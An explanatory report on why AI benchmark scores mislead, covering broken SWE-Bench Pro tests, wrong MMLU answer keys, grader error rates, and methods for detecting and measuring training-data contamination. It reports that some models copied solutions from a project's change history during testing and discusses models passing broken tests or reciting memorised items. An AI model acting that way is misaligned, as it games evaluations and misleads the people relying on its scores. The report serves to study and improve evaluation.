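OpenAI sorted the faults into four types. The earlier audit had already found two of them, overly strict tests and unstated requirements. The other two were low-coverage tests, which check so little that an incomplete fix can pass, and misleading instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of misleading instructions from Open Library, an online book catalogue. The task description specifies one space, but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

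The engineers agreed with the agents about the type of fault in 74% of cases. They disagreed most about low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's items and the agents in 4.1%. Neither group reviewed the 445 items that the filter passed, so the true number of broken items may be higher.

OpenAI published these results on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, and withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro without recommending a replacement. Scale AI appears not to have replied in public. It had already removed some faulty tests in February, including some that passed only if the year was 2025, according to the project's code page, *SWE-Bench Pro*.

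*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had already warned of faults in the benchmark the day after OpenAI recommended it. The post describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen items, done with help from Claude, in which the most common fault was lenient tests. Random selection gives lenient tests a fair chance of turning up, unlike an audit that starts with failures.

The post also describes a test that requires a wrong answer. Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, had a bug that made its "is not one of" check behave exactly like "is one of". The developers later fixed the bug, but the benchmark uses the tests from before the fix. One of them checks whether 3 is absent from a list that does not contain it, and the expected answer is "false", so a model that programs the check correctly fails.

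A reader of the post had audited the whole benchmark and judged 15% to 24% of the items unsolvable. The reader reported this on the project's code page and got no answer.

### How a model can pass broken items

Wombatech, a website that tracks coding scores, attributes a score of 80.3% to Claude Fable 5, run with Anthropic's own scaffold. That is 587 of the 731 public items, more than a model could pass if broken items were impossible. By the agents' count, only 531 items are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones, worth 7.7 percentage points. By the engineers' count, only 482 are sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones, worth 14.4 points. The model probably failed some sound items too, in which case it passed even more broken ones.

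Low-coverage tests are one explanation. In one item, from the forum software NodeBB, the task is to let users register with an invitation and no email address. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* points out that both of the item's tests still supply an email address, so neither checks the new feature. The post suggests that the programmers had only updated old tests to match a change in how the code is called. Such tests can fail on the old code and pass on the new code, which is all the benchmark's selection rule requires.

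Models can also guess an unstated detail that they have not memorized from training. For example, a function that returns an annotation might well be called `get_annotation`, especially if other functions in the project follow the same naming style.

The Decoder reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied the solution from the project's change history during the test. Epoch AI prevents this in its own runs of SWE-bench Verified by deleting all history after the date of the issue and blocking internet access.

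Faulty items do not affect all models equally. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, against 64 to 84 on the other tests in the Artificial Analysis index. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76, and it overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, so faulty items may not account for the whole change.

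### Errors in answer keys

Multiple-choice tests have a simpler grader, but it makes mistakes when the answer key is wrong. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder looked for errors in the key of MMLU, the test of school and professional knowledge. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that they gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They examined 69 disputed questions and found that the key was wrong for 63. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the cases the researchers resolved.

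The 63 errors amount to 1.2% of the questions, so a model that knew every answer would score at most 98.8%. A loss of 1.2 points hardly matters when models score 60%, but it can exceed the difference between two models that both score above 90%. The true number of errors may be higher, because if the models have learned a mistake that is also in the key, their answers will match it and nobody will dispute the question.

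A wrong key usually lowers the scores of good models. It can also raise the score of a model that makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, or that has memorised the key.

Very hard questions are more difficult to check. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains expert-level questions from a large group of contributors. Few people are qualified to verify an answer at the edge of a specialist field, so when a strong model's answer differs from the key, it is not obvious which is wrong.

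Scale Labs, which built the 2,500-question benchmark with the Center for AI Safety, also removed questions whose answers were too easy to find on the web. It identified them using models with search tools and replaced some with good questions held in reserve. Even with a correct answer key, a searchable question raises the score of a model with web access without showing that the model can reason about the subject.

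The two organisations have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. A model's scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. Correcting or removing wrong answers in the answer key raises the score of a model that had answered those questions correctly, and the choice of which other questions to keep can raise or lower it.

### Measuring a grader's errors

Datacurve, the start-up that makes the DeepSWE benchmark, measured how often DeepSWE's tests and SWE-Bench Pro's tests reject correct patches and accept wrong ones. It chose 30 items at random from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations on each item three times, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. Based on its judgments, SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of the correct patches and accepted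 8.5% of the wrong ones, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE's tests. Datacurve has an interest in this result, and the model it used as a judge can make mistakes.

These two error rates are enough to estimate how a grader distorts scores. If a model really solves a share p of the items, 76% of its correct patches pass, along with 8.5% of its wrong ones. Its expected score is therefore:

0.76 × p + 0.085 × (1 − p)

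| Items really solved | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 10% | 15.3% |
| 26% | 26% |
| 50% | 42.3% |
| 90% | 69.3% |
| 100% | 76% |

Such a grader scores weak models too high and strong ones too low, so a real difference of 40 points between two models appears as 27.

The formula assumes that the error rates are the same for every model. This cannot be quite right, because the formula gives a maximum score of 76% and the best reported score is 80.3%. Strict tests probably reject fewer correct patches from some models than from others, because those models guess or remember the details that the tests require.

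Datacurve's method depends on a language model being a better judge than the tests, and a disagreement between the two does not show which is wrong. The software company Faros AI compared its own model judge with SWE-Bench Pro's tests on 509 patches. The judge rated 152 patches that had failed the tests above the average for patches that had passed. Faros AI treated these as possible errors by the judge and had people read each one.

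Anyone who uses a model as a grader can check it by having people mark a sample of the same answers. They need to count the correct answers it rejects separately from the wrong answers it accepts. If a grader disagrees with people on 10% of answers, the score is 10 points too low when all the errors are rejected correct answers, and 10 points too high when they are all accepted wrong ones. If the errors are evenly divided, the score may be right on average even though 10% of the verdicts are wrong.

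### Which faults raise scores and which lower them

The table lists the main faults with their usual effect and a way to look for each.

| Fault | Usual effect on scores | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict test | Lowers | Write several different correct solutions and run the test on each |
| Unstated requirement | Lowers | Match every test to a line in the instructions |
| Misleading instructions | Lowers | Follow the instructions literally and run the test |
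| Item that does not run, or a bug in the scoring software | Lowers | Score the reference solutions |
| Wrong answer key | Lowers, except for models that make or memorise the same mistake | Review questions on which strong models agree with each other but not with the key |
| Low-coverage test | Raises | Submit a deliberately incomplete solution |
| Solution available during the test | Raises | Read the record of what the model did |
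| Answer easy to find on the web | Raises for models with web access | Try the question on a model with a search tool |

The best remedy is to remove the faulty items and recalculate the scores, which can change the top-ranked model. Suppose model A passes 400 of the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified, including 10 of the 82 faulty ones, and model B passes 398, all of them sound. A leads by 80.0% to 79.6% on the full benchmark, but B leads by 95.2% to 93.3% on the 418 sound items.

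Outsiders cannot use OpenAI's results to do this calculation for real models because, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI published the findings of both audits but not its verdicts on individual items.

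## Finding out whether the model has seen the test

A correct answer to a sound question is weak evidence of ability if the model learned the answer in training. This contamination usually raises scores. It is easiest to find when the training data can be searched and hardest when the model can only be prompted.

### How test material reaches a model

Test questions reach a model most directly when its training data includes a copy of the benchmark's files. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that people quickly copy new benchmarks into other repositories, forums and datasets. A developer who excludes the official website may therefore still collect the questions elsewhere. Restricting access to the official copy only partly solves the problem, because the training data may include a derived dataset or the output of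 another model that learned the questions.

Discussions and worked solutions can reveal an answer without including the rest of the test. The solutions to SWE-bench were public before the benchmark existed. Later versions of each project's code usually contain the fix, and the release notes may describe it.

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for MMLU questions. They took nine questions from each of the benchmark's 57 subjects and entered the first 150 characters of each question in a search engine. They flagged a question if the top five excerpts contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences, which was true of 13.8% of the 513 questions. Anyone can download the complete MMLU test, so this figure reflects how easily a search finds the questions on ordinary web pages, not what any model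 learned.

Rewritten test items are harder to exclude from training data. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists paraphrases, fragments of solutions, and training examples written by other models as material that remains after a developer removes exact copies. Translations remain too. Developers also commission large sets of practice questions for fine-tuning, and these may be based on test items.

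Test items can also end up in reinforcement-learning data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, examined the training data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The reinforcement-learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported scores. The team has since corrected the error.

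### GPQA questions in the training data of Soofi S

A consortium of German research institutes and companies released Soofi S, an open model for German and English, in July 2026. Shortly afterwards, people examining its published training data found rephrased questions from GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. The rephrased questions were in English and machine-translated German, and some came from GPQA Diamond, a subset that developers often use to compare models.

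*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the finding and explained the cause. The questions came from a dataset called QA-base, which the team had meant to fill with rephrased practice questions from 25 benchmarks. Many benchmarks have separate training and test portions, and the software that built QA-base selected portions by name. GPQA has only a test portion, but Hugging Face, the website that hosts it, labels it "train" by default. The software therefore treated the whole test as practice material.

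The team had monitored benchmark scores during this stage of training and noticed nothing unusual. The score on GPQA Diamond rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, with no jump when the contaminated data entered training. The score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, rose by 18.3 points over the same period, so GPQA Diamond's gain of 11.1 points looked ordinary. It is unclear how much of that gain came from the GPQA questions, because the model was also learning from trillions of other words.

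A wider audit found that the same mistake had put three other benchmarks in the training data: TruthfulQA, BLiMP and Inverse Scaling. The team had not reported scores on any of them. It withdrew its GPQA results, recalculated the averages for all 16 models in its comparison and released a corrected dataset. It now checks each portion of a dataset against the original publication and searches the final training data for word sequences from its tests. The search should find exact copies, but it could miss rephrased questions like the ones that caused the problem.

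The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports that project members cited the incident as an argument for openness, because outsiders found the questions by reading the data. If the consortium had kept the data private, the scores alone would have given outsiders little reason for suspicion.

### Searching the training data for matching words

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words. To check a test item, a developer searches the training data for the item's n-grams. If the number or share that match exceeds a chosen limit, the developer removes the matching training text or marks the item as contaminated. The GPT-3 team used 13-word sequences, and the GPT-4 team searched for matching strings of 50 characters.

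Matching 13-word sequences misses even lightly edited copies. A 20-word question contains eight such sequences, all of which include the tenth word, so replacing that word with a synonym leaves no match. Shorter sequences catch more edited copies, but they also match ordinary phrases in unrelated documents. Software bugs can also undermine the filtering, and *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren et al., 2023) cites GPT-3 as an example.

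### Searching for items with the same meaning

Soft contamination is contamination by items that mean the same as test items but share little of their wording. To find it, a tester can compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

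cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A value of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction, and unrelated texts usually have much lower values. Two problems on the same subject can have a high value but need different solutions, so a person or another model then has to compare the texts.

Spiesberger and colleagues applied this method to all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text. They searched for matches to two programming benchmarks, MBPP (short Python exercises) and CodeForces (competition problems). For each item, they retrieved the 100 most similar texts from each of five training datasets. They used one Gemini model to classify each text as a duplicate or not, and a stronger one to recheck the texts classified as duplicates.

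A training text counted as a duplicate if it posed the same task or a broader one that included it, or if it supplied the idea needed to solve it. For example, one MBPP item asks for a function that turns a list containing other lists into a single flat list. The training data included a function that did the same job with different code and variable names.

Every MBPP item had at least one duplicate, as did 75.9% of the CodeForces items. The CodeForces figure would have been 28.4% if the researchers had checked only the most similar text for each item. Only about 4 in 10,000 items in the training data were duplicates, but the data is so large that most test items still had one. However, the researchers found no duplicates of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about long stories.

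They describe their rates as lower bounds because their first judge missed some duplicates and they checked only the texts most similar to each item. On 190 hand-labelled pairs, that judge recognised at least 96% of the identical or equivalent pairs but missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which one task was only part of the other.

False positives have the opposite effect. The first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. At that rate, an item with 100 unrelated candidates would have a 99.7% chance of at least one false match (1 − 0.945¹⁰⁰). The figures therefore depend heavily on the second judge. The CodeForces result is well below 99.7%, which suggests that the two checks together made far fewer such errors.

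A duplicate in the training data also does not prove that a benchmark leaked. Many programmers have written a function to flatten a list without ever seeing MBPP. But if a model has trained on such a function, its success at the task is still poor evidence that it could solve an unfamiliar one.

Spiesberger and colleagues then tested how many of the duplicates they had confirmed would be removed by filters that developers use.

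| Filter | Share of CodeForces duplicates removed | Share of MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| 13-word sequences, as for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| 50-character strings, as for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3's filter | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's filter | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All the filters tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

A developer can therefore truthfully report that it filtered test items out of its training data and still have trained on equivalents of most of those items.

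### Likelihood tests

A tester without the training data may still be able to see the model's probabilities. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on.

Min-K% Prob uses only an item's least probable tokens, because unfamiliar text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probabilities. The tester runs the item through the model, selects the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages the logarithms of those probabilities. Suppose an item has ten tokens and K is 20. If the two lowest probabilities are 0.01 and 0.04, the average is −3.9. If they are 0.3 and 0.4, the average is −1.1, and the model is more likely to have seen the item.

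The tester still has to decide how high a score must be to count as suspicious. An item made of common phrases can score high even if the model never saw it, while rare names can keep the score low for an item it did see. The right cutoff differs between models and subjects, and the method does not guarantee any particular rate of false positives.

### The item-order test

Oren and colleagues devised a test that does control the rate of false positives. It applies to benchmarks whose items are in an arbitrary order, as many are, a property called exchangeability. A model that has never seen the benchmark is no more likely to assign a high probability to the published order than to any other. A model that trained on the benchmark file may have memorised which item follows which, and so assign a higher probability to the published order.

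The tester joins all the items into one long text in their published order and records the probability that the model assigns to it. The tester then does the same for m random orders and calculates a p-value:

p = (number of random orders with a higher probability than the published order + 1) / (m + 1)

If the tester tries 99 random orders and the model assigns two of them a higher probability than the published one, the p-value is (2 + 1) / (99 + 1), or 0.03. For a model that had not seen the file, the published order would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would come in the top three 3% of the time. A tester who flags models with a p-value of 0.05 or less will wrongly flag at most 5% of models that have not seen the file.

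With 99 random orders, p cannot be lower than 0.01, and smaller values need many more runs. Oren and colleagues therefore developed a faster version of the test, which splits the benchmark into groups of neighbouring items and shuffles the items within each group. The table shows invented log probabilities for five groups, where a number closer to zero means a higher probability.

| Group | Published order | Average of shuffled orders | Difference |
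|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −812.4 | −814.5 | 2.1 |
| 2 | −790.2 | −791.6 | 1.4 |
| 3 | −835.0 | −838.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | −801.7 | −802.3 | 0.6 |
| 5 | −820.5 | −822.4 | 1.9 |

For a clean model, the differences should average about zero. Here they average 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.89. A t-test, which compares the average with the variation between groups, gives t = 1.8 / (0.89 / √5) ≈ 4.5 and a p-value of about 0.005. The false-positive guarantee is approximate in this version and improves with more groups.

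The researchers checked the test by training a model with 1.4 billion weights on Wikipedia text and ten known test sets, which they repeated between 1 and 100 times. The test gave p-values close to zero for sets that appeared at least ten times, and it sometimes detected a set that appeared only twice. They then tested four public models and found little evidence of widespread contamination.

*MEGAVERSE* (2023), a comparison of models across many languages, applied the test to small open models with a stricter cutoff of 0.001. The test flagged several multilingual benchmarks, including XCOPA and PAWS-X, for the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. A strict cutoff makes sense for a study that runs many tests, because at 0.05, a hundred tests of clean models would produce about five false alarms.

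The test will miss a model that trained on the items in a different order, on paraphrases or on just a few copies. It would also probably miss a model that learned the answers to SWE-bench from the original GitHub projects, where the fixes are not in the benchmark's order. If the designers sorted the items by subject or difficulty, the model may assign the published order a higher probability for that reason, and the test's guarantee no longer holds.

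### Why detection weakens after reinforcement learning

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, deliberately contaminated models and tested whether ten methods could detect the contamination. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on half the questions from six benchmarks, with worked answers from a stronger model. A good detection method should give these questions higher values than the other half. They measured how often each method ranked a randomly chosen seen question above a randomly chosen unseen one, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

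Three likelihood tests, including Min-K% Prob, scored 73.4% on average after the fine-tuning. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on questions from outside the benchmarks, and the average fell to 58.3%. After a longer run of 156 training steps, the three tests did little better than guessing. The model's benchmark scores were still inflated, so the training had not removed the effect of the contamination. Further fine-tuning on clean data, without reinforcement learning, did not hide the contamination from the tests.

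The researchers traced the effect to clipping, a feature of GRPO, the training method they used. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the better ones more probable. Clipping ignores a token once its probability has changed too much, which limits how far one update can move the model.

Likelihood tests depend on a gap in the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to an answer:

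G = average loss on unseen questions − average loss on seen questions

Both averages cover only correct answers. On unseen questions, the model's correct answers vary more, and clipping removes more of the unusual ones from the calculation. According to Wang and colleagues, typical correct answers then dominate the update, the loss falls faster on unseen questions than on seen ones, and G shrinks.

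The researchers' experiments support this explanation. A simple likelihood test scored 75.5% before reinforcement learning and 61.3% after GRPO, but 73.3% after GRPO with clipping switched off. Under a second training method, it scored 57.6% with clipping and 74.4% without.

Contamination was also hard to detect when it happened in the last stage of training. The researchers took models that already reasoned well and fine-tuned them on benchmark questions with worked solutions. Most detection methods then performed close to chance, because the models had become more confident on unseen questions as well as seen ones, leaving little difference to detect.

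These experiments used models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Leading commercial models are much larger and typically go through far more reinforcement learning, which is good reason to distrust a likelihood test that finds no contamination in them. However, the experiments did not measure the effect at that scale.

### Markers placed in the benchmark

Benchmark designers can make contamination easier to detect by putting a canary string, a long random sequence of characters, in every file before they publish. Developers can then search their training data for the string and discard any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, its training data almost certainly included a document that contained it. A string of 32 hexadecimal digits has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so reproducing it by chance is practically impossible.

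The canary-string method fails when someone copies the questions without the string, as people do when they discuss a single item or translate a test. It can also fail if a model read the file only once and did not memorise the string. Conversely, a model could learn the string from a page that mentions it without including any test items. OpenAI recommends that designers put benchmark files behind a password and that developers filter strictly for canary strings.

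*DyePack*, by Cheng, Wang and colleagues, proposes adding special items to a benchmark, as banks hide dye among banknotes. The items contain hidden patterns, each linked to a randomly chosen answer. A model trained on the test will tend to give those answers, while a clean model will match them only by chance. With eight patterns and four possible answers each, a clean model that guessed would match six or more about 0.4% of the time. The tester needs only the model's answers, but the benchmark's designers must add the items before release, and a developer who noticed them could remove them.

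### Asking the model to complete items

For benchmarks without markers, a tester can hide part of an item and ask the model to supply it. Reddy and Karmakar did this with their 513 MMLU questions and six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. In one task, they hid a wrong answer option, told the model which option was correct and asked for the exact text of the hidden one. In the other, they hid a word in the question.

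On average, the models reproduced the wrong option exactly in 14.2% of cases and the missing word in 47.4%. Reddy and Karmakar also counted a wrong option as recalled if at least half its words matched. Combining these criteria, they flagged 72.5% of the questions and concluded that the models had memorised most of the test.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The study compares the models with random guessing, but a model that has never seen a question can often work out a missing word from the rest of the sentence. Wrong options can be predictable too. In MMLU's section on moral scenarios, every question has the same four options, so the three visible ones reveal the fourth. A fairer comparison would use similar questions that no model could have seen.

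The results for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, also look suspicious. It never reproduced a missing word or option exactly, yet it had the highest partial-match rate, 76.6%. Reddy and Karmakar interpret this as a diffuse form of memory. A simpler explanation is that the software compared the hidden text with the model's long written reasoning, which would contain many of the right words but never match exactly.

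Song and colleagues tested for memorization by checking whether models scored higher on damaged questions than on complete ones. In the control condition, one copy of a model passed on each question in full and a second copy answered it. In the other condition, several copies each deleted part of the question, reworded the rest and added irrelevant material, and a final copy answered from the combined versions. A model should rarely score higher on the damaged questions, but several did. The researchers suggest that the fragments led the models to recall the test. However, rewording can also make a question clearer, and with only 100 questions, chance could shift a score by several points.

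### OpenAI's probe of SWE-bench Verified

After GPT-5.2 solved 31 nearly impossible items in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every item in the benchmark.

GPT-5 received the item's ID, its description, the human fix and the tests. It had up to 15 turns to extract this information from the other model, and could change its approach after each reply. It could rewrite the other model's background instructions or supply the first words of its answer. A judge model rated how much specific information each reply contained. Since GPT-5 knew the answers, a second judge checked whether its hints had given too much away in the strongest cases. People then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

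Each of the three models recited details of at least one item:

- GPT-5.2 received an item's ID and part of its description, which concerned an unnecessary database query in Django when a username is missing. It produced the exact fix, including a check for a missing password that the hint had not mentioned.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that a fix had changed in Astropy, an astronomy library. It also quoted a programmer's comment word for word, along with the four lines of code below it.
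- Gemini 3 Flash received only an item's ID. It described the bug, which let usernames end with an invisible line break, and gave the correct fix with its line numbers.

These replies are strong evidence that the training data of all three models included text about some of the items. A model is very unlikely to guess a programmer's comment word for word, or to work out a bug from an ID.

The replies do not prove that any developer trained on the benchmark's own files, because the same fixes and comments are in the projects' public repositories. Each ID contains the number of the original pull request, so a model could have learned which fix belongs to which ID from GitHub. The replies are not evidence of intent either, since any developer that collects public code is likely to collect these projects.

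OpenAI did not publish how many items each model recited, so the probe cannot show which model is the most contaminated or what share of the benchmark is affected. It also cannot show how much contamination raised the scores, because a model may recite a fix that it could have written unaided.

The 31 solved items are weaker evidence than the recitations, because the model may have guessed the missing details rather than remembered them. The exception is the Django item whose missing parameter GPT-5.2 named in its reasoning.

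The same procedure found fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix. The models may have seen less of this benchmark, but its fixes are also much longer on average, which makes them harder to reproduce in full even for a model trained on them.

### Why outsiders can rarely clear a closed model

The most powerful methods need access that companies with closed models seldom give.

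| Method | What the tester needs | Available for most closed models? |
|---|---|---|
| Word-sequence or embedding search | The training data | No |
| Min-K% Prob and the item-order test | The model's probabilities for a text that the tester supplies | Rarely |
| Canary strings and marked items | Markers that the designers added before release | Only for some benchmarks |
| Completion prompts | The model's replies | Yes |

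Completion prompts can show that a model has memorised an item, but a model that fails to complete an item may still have seen it. It may have learned from a paraphrase, or its developer may have trained it not to reproduce copyrighted material. A different prompt might also have worked, which is why GPT-5 had 15 turns.

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is contaminated, and uses a contamination check that detects 30% of contaminated models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. A positive result raises the probability of contamination to 86%, but a negative result lowers it only to 42%.

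A developer could let an independent auditor search its training data under a confidentiality agreement. That would be much better evidence than a failed probe, but the auditor would have to look for paraphrases as well as exact copies, and a large model's training data contains trillions of words. Even for Olmo 3, whose data is public, the search for MuSR duplicates covered only 1% of the pretraining text.

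## Measuring how much exposure raises a score

Finding test items in a model's training data does not show how far they raised its score. The exposure effect is the difference between two scores:

exposure effect = score after training with the test items − score after the same training without them

Developers usually train a large model only once, so nobody knows what it would have scored without the test items in its training data. The consortium behind Soofi S faced this problem after it found the GPQA questions in its data. Singh points out in *LeakScale* (2026) that training on a test item may not change how a model answers it, while a short fact about a test can change a model's answers even though a search for matching text would miss it.

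Researchers estimate how much exposure raises a score in two main ways. In a controlled exposure experiment, they train models that differ only in whether the training data includes the test items. This measures the effect directly, but the cost limits most such experiments to small models. The other way is to test an existing model on new or rewritten items. This works even for closed models, but the new items may be harder or easier than the old ones.

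### Models trained on copies of a test

Schaeffer and colleagues trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with copies of the MATH test, which has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The models had between 34 million and 344 million weights, and the number of copies ranged from 0 to 3,162. Scores stayed near the baseline with up to 10 copies and jumped at about 100.

A hundred copies contain about 140 million tokens, or 2% of the 6.9 billion that the largest model trained on. An accidental leak would make up a far smaller share of a corpus of trillions of tokens.

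The probabilities that the models assigned to the solutions changed much sooner than the scores did. After training on a single copy, most models assigned the solutions a higher probability than the researchers extrapolated for unlimited training on clean data. Exposure can therefore be detected before it visibly affects a score.

The researchers tested what the models had learned by rewording the problems, or by keeping the wording and changing the numbers. The gains vanished on both versions, and no model solved more than 0.04% of the changed problems. The models had memorised solutions without learning to solve similar problems. However, clean models of this size could solve almost none of the problems either, so we cannot tell from this experiment what a more capable model would learn from the same copies.

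Three things weakened the effect of the memorised solutions:

- **Fresh data.** Longer training on new text made contaminated models assign lower probabilities to the test solutions. The researchers did not report scores for this experiment.
- **Sampling temperature.** This setting controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At 0, it always takes the most probable one. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.
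- **Solution length.** A model that recites a solution has to get every token right. With a 99.9% chance of success at each token, it would complete a 100-token solution 90% of the time but a 1,000-token solution only 37% of the time.

Multiple-choice tests require much less recall, and a few copies can raise a score. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, mixed questions from seven benchmarks into the training data and held back 10,000 others for comparison. The table shows accuracy for their smallest and largest models, each trained on about 20 tokens per weight.

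| Copies of each question | 124 million weights | 1.6 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.2% | 52.1% |
| 4 | 48.1% | 67.6% |
| 12 | 56.9% | 82.3% |
| 32 | 80.7% | 91.9% |
| 144 | 96.5% | 95.4% |

Four copies raised the larger model's accuracy by 15.5 points and the smaller model's by 5.9. When both models trained on the same 7 billion tokens, the gains were about 20 and 5 points.

### Forgetting and later training

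Most current models train on far more than 20 tokens per weight, and the additional text can erase the effect of earlier exposure. Bordt and colleagues gave their smallest model up to 144 copies of the test questions early in training. After about 12.5 billion more tokens of new text, its accuracy on those questions was no higher than on questions it had never seen. The new text had to be varied, because part of the effect remained when the model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens.

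The researchers also added four copies of each of four benchmarks to the training data of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, and continued training it. Its scores rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of its remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. On two of the benchmarks, about two points of the gain remained.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with small and large doses and also found forgetting, but the effect of 144 copies stayed statistically significant after long further training. Bordt and colleagues found that the effect was strongest when questions were spread evenly through training, even compared with concentrating them near the end.

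Post-training can bring back an effect of contamination that seemed to have disappeared. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) added five copies of GSM8K and MBPP to the first 2 billion tokens of a 25-billion-token training run, using four models with 0.5 to 4 billion weights. By the end of the run, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones.

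The researchers then post-trained both groups on clean data. In all but one reported case, the contaminated models moved ahead by more than 2 points, and the largest gap was 4 points. On a test of about 1,000 questions, chance alone can produce a gap of about 4 points between two models that each score around 50%, so the repeated pattern across models is better evidence than any single gap.

A developer who checks for an exposure effect before post-training may therefore find none, even though the finished model's score is too high.

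### Recalling a fact that cannot be worked out

When a model answers correctly, we usually can't tell whether it remembered the answer or worked it out. Singh removed this ambiguity by writing tasks whose answers nobody could work out. Each task is a short database query or Python function with one value missing. In one type, a function must select records above a missing threshold, which could be 3, 5, 7 or 9. The model sees these four options and the task's ID, but only a private list links the ID to the right value.

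There were 2,048 such groups of tasks, or families. For each of two models, Singh trained pairs of adapters (small sets of additional weights), one on the answers to half the families and the other on the answers to the remaining half. Every family therefore had a score from an exposed adapter and an unexposed one, so differences in difficulty between families cannot explain any gap between the two.

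| Model and task type | Unexposed | Exposed | Gain in points | Gain on reworded tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 3.21 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 7.50 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 10.31 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 4.09 |

Guessing among four options gives an average score of 25%. If a model guesses whenever it does not remember the answer, a gain of 10.66 points means that it remembered about 14% of the answers (10.66 ÷ 75), and a gain of 3.22 points means about 4%. The training data included each answer 64 times, in two formats. The gains were still between 2.80 and 5.60 points after the names of the tables and data fields were changed.

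This is strong evidence that exposure can raise a score without improving any skill. The sizes of the gains are specific to the experiment, because Singh chose adapter strength and sampling temperature separately for each model and task type.

### Training on rewritten test items

Spiesberger and colleagues studied material from which a model could learn a method as well as an answer. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half the items of a benchmark, either copied exactly or rewritten, with reasoning supplied by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested the model on the original versions of both halves. The table shows the change in its score in percentage points.

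| Benchmark | Training items | Half used for training | Other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | Exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 |
| MuSR | Rewritten | +19.7 to +21.5 | +20.0 to +21.9 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Rewritten | −8.9 to +2.3 | −8.5 to −0.1 |
| MBPP (short programs) | Exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 |
| MBPP | Rewritten | +8.7 | +7.2 |

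Olmo 3 improved as much on MuSR items left out of its training data as on those included, so it had learned something about that kind of problem. Training on texts that only resembled MuSR items produced no such gain. The model did not improve on TrueDetective, another test of reasoning about stories, but it scored close to chance there, so a small improvement might not have been detectable. But training on rewritten MBPP items raised the score on HumanEval, a different programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%.

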